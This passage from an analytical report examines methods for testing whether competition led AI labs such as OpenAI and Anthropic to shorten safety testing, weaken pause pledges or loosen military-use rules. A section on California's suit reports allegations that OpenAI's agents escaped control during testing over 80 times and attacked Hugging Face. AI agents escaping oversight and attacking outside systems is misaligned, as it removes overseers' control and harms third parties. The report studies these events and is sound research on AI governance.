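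The method works best when nothing else happens at the same time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes how Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Dario Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run. But the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay.

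Frequent rival releases cause a similar problem. The lead in Epoch AI's index changes about every seven weeks, so a study that followed a lab for three months after one release would usually include another. Labs may also hear of a launch in advance and hurry before it happens. A model that gets a short test also comes out sooner, so it is more likely to appear just after a rival's launch even if the launch had no influence. The investigator can avoid this last error by comparing the lab's testing schedule on the day before the launch with its schedule a few weeks later.

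An unexpected event that changes competition without any lab choosing it would be especially useful for separating competitive pressure from other causes. The US government created one when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. OpenAI then faced less competition for two weeks, until it limited the release of its own GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If OpenAI had extended its testing schedule in those two weeks, that would suggest that competition had been keeping testing short. However, the order also showed OpenAI that the government might act against an unsafe release, which is a reason to test more regardless of competition.

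### Comparing more and less exposed companies

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group of companies to estimate what would have happened without the increase in competition. In this invented example, four companies each test their models for 60 days until competition increases sharply for two of them.

| Companies | Days of testing before | Days of testing after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
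| Two more exposed to competition | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Two less exposed | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −20 |

The less exposed companies also shortened their tests, perhaps because of better tools, so only the extra 20 days cut by the more exposed companies count as the effect of competition. This estimate is right if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the increase in competition, and if the increase had no effect on the less exposed group.

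The second assumption is a serious problem here. Suppose better tools would have saved every company 5 days, and the less exposed companies cut another 15 because they were also worried about the race. Competition then led the exposed companies to cut 35 days of testing, but the estimate is still 20 because the method subtracts the less exposed companies' reaction. The estimate shrinks as the two groups' reactions become more similar, and it would be zero if all four companies had reacted equally, so this method can miss a race to the bottom that affects the whole industry.

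The first assumption can fail in the other direction. If the exposed companies' tools saved them 15 days more than the others' tools did, competition would explain only 5 of the 20 days.

Four companies are also too few to rule out chance. A one-sided permutation test, which looks only for larger cuts at the more exposed companies, compares the real difference with the difference under every possible assignment of the labels "more exposed" and "less exposed". The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. There are only six ways to choose two companies out of four, so even if the real difference is the largest, the p-value can't be below about 0.17. The usual threshold is 0.05. Three exposed companies out of six would allow 20 choices and could just reach it. Studying more releases from the same four companies would make their averages more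 precise, but there would still be only six ways to label them.

Anthropic and OpenAI are arguably more exposed to competitive pressure than Google and Meta, because they depend on selling AI and can't fall back on advertising. Between 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gained an average of 0.75 points in the Future of Life Institute's index, compared with 0.57 for Google DeepMind and Meta. The more exposed pair improved more, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a race to the bottom. But there are only six ways to choose two of the four companies, and pairing OpenAI with Meta gives an even larger difference, so the p-value is two in six, or 0.33.

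That comparison would be weak even with more companies. The index's questions changed, and all four companies were already competing in 2024. The head of Google's Gemini product acknowledged in 2025 that the race had affected Google too. An experiment could avoid some of these problems by giving only some players rivals, but every player in the race game described earlier had a rival.

### Checking the story inside a company

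Process tracing examines a single decision in detail. The investigator lists the competing explanations, works out what documents, timing and testimony to expect if each were true, and then looks for them. If a rival's launch caused a lab to shorten a test, the order to shorten it should come after managers learned of the launch, and someone should have mentioned the launch. If better tools were the cause, there should be a record of the tools working before anyone changed the schedule.

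Evidence is valuable if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. As an invented example, suppose an investigator starts by thinking that competition and better tools are equally likely causes. An internal message ordering a shorter test because of a rival might turn up in 40 per cent of cases where competition was the cause and 5 per cent of cases where it wasn't. Finding one would raise the probability of competition from 50 to 89 per cent. A public statement blaming competitors might appear in 60 per cent of cases where competition was the cause and 40 per cent where it wasn't, so it would raise the probability only to 60 per cent. This is why one dated internal message can be stronger evidence than many interviews.

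Whether competitive pressure explains a dropped commitment can depend on when the company dropped it, as a dispute from May 2025 shows. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without keeping this promise, eight days after updating its policy. The timing suggests that Anthropic dropped the promise to meet a launch deadline. But Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy does include capability thresholds for ASL-4, though Obsolete replied that the detailed warning tests it had promised were missing. If Anthropic abandoned the promise in October, the launch seven months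 later is a much less likely cause. Drafts from the two revisions could settle whether the launch was the cause, but they would support a competitive explanation only if they also mentioned rivals.

### Allegations, self-justifications and admissions

Most of the available evidence on motive consists of statements, and their value depends on who made them and what that person stood to gain. An allegation still has to be proved, and a self-justification is a company's explanation that excuses its own conduct. An admission is usually more credible than either because it goes against the interests of the person making it.

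Anthropic's prospectus doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In it, the company warns investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, TechCentral.ie reports. It also says that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a new model could soon become expensive.

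These statements are good evidence that the company has an incentive to cut safety work, but not that it did so. Anthropic was saying that caution might slow it down, which presents the company as the careful one. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. But Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* cites a warning that a serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prevent accidents, and to want its rivals to prevent them too.

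Executives tend to describe the race to the bottom as a danger that their own company resists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such a race can make the risks of AI more acute, and that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". His claims about a race to the top need the same scrutiny. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account that he asks new employees who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Rivals' hiring records could show whether they adopted the practices after hearing this from candidates.

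Employees are often better witnesses, but they don't all speak independently of their employers. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition is partly testimony about competition, but also an explanation that suits the companies. It also concerns the pace of development, which a lab could maintain without shortening its tests. Testimony about particular decisions, such as the accounts of OpenAI's shorter tests, is more useful.

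### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, broke its own internal policies, and in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

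The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but doesn't claim direct knowledge. No court had tested them when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported on the case. Also, the accusation about culture concerns growth and speed, which are not the same as rivalry.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. His reply doesn't settle the cause either. Every lab might have the problem because AI agents are hard to control, or because every lab is rushing.

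According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has also called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest "significantly more" in stopping such behaviour quickly (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI concedes in these statements that its earlier controls were inadequate, but it doesn't explain why.

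The suit may eventually produce better evidence. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state therefore seems to have sued without most of the internal records that would show why OpenAI left the tests unmonitored. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over those records, more thorough process tracing could become possible.

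### Verdicts on four cases

The table applies the three methods to the main changes in safety practice. The ratings are judgments about how well the evidence supports competition as a cause. A weak rating does not mean competition had no effect.

| Case | Timing | Comparison between companies | Documents and testimony | Support for a competitive cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Its lead had shrunk, but METR's access later grew longer | No comparable figures from other labs | Insiders named rivals; OpenAI cited automation | Moderate |
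| Weakened pause pledges, 2025 and 2026 | Changes came as leads grew short | Several close rivals changed, leaving no good comparison group | Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rivals into their rules | Strong for Anthropic, moderate for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, weak for Meta |
| Looser rules on military use, 2024 to 2026 | Some changes followed a rival's, but others followed political events | Anthropic, though heavily exposed, kept two bans | Google cited a global race; the Pentagon set the terms | Weak as the original cause, moderate as added pressure |
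| Pauses in 2026 | Most followed incidents or new findings about a model | Both of the more exposed labs paused | Companies cited security and alignment | Weak for starting them, unknown for their length |

The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests would be strong if insiders had provided dated schedules as well as their recollections. To determine whether competition was the cause, an investigator would need the testing schedule for every major release since 2023, at OpenAI and its rivals, with each revision and the reason for it. The investigator would also need records of the expert hours and computing power used in testing, and of the faults found before and after release. If OpenAI shortened tests just after rivals' announcements and then missed more faults, competition would be the likely cause. If it found as many faults in less time, its explanation that automation made testing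 faster would be more convincing.

The evidence for competitive pressure is strongest for the change to Anthropic's pause pledge, because both the new rule and interviews mention competitors. But there was at least one other motive, since Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an argument that would apply even without rivals. Earlier drafts of the rule and the minutes of Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust could show which argument came first. If Anthropic later had a clear lead with a highly capable model and still didn't delay, competition would look more like an excuse. For OpenAI, the most useful evidence would be a record of any decision in which it invoked its competitor clause.

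Political and commercial pressure are hard to separate in military use because the government is also a customer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases. Political pressure can therefore produce commercial losses that rivals may exploit. Negotiating records would be the most useful evidence for separating the two pressures. They could show whether a company gave up a restriction only after officials told it that a rival had accepted their terms, which would mean competition mattered. If the company agreed before any rival was involved, government demand would be enough to explain its decision.

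When OpenAI paused, incidents were much of the reason. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced it to pause training, according to Axios. Anthropic also postponed a training run, but Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He argues there that the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to security, safety and related teams, with more than 100 others to follow.

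If Anthropic really accepted that delay while its rivals were close, the decision is evidence against a strict race to the bottom. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training begins. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presented the delay as new, although the prospectus had mentioned it as a business risk five weeks earlier. Smaller research projects also continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

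Competition could have shortened the pauses even if it didn't prevent them. To find out, an investigator would need to know what conditions each company set for restarting when it paused, and what evidence it had when it restarted. If a company restarted without meeting its conditions, soon after messages about a rival's launch, that would strongly suggest competitive pressure. For Anthropic's delay, the investigator should first ask for the training schedule from before the company decided to postpone.
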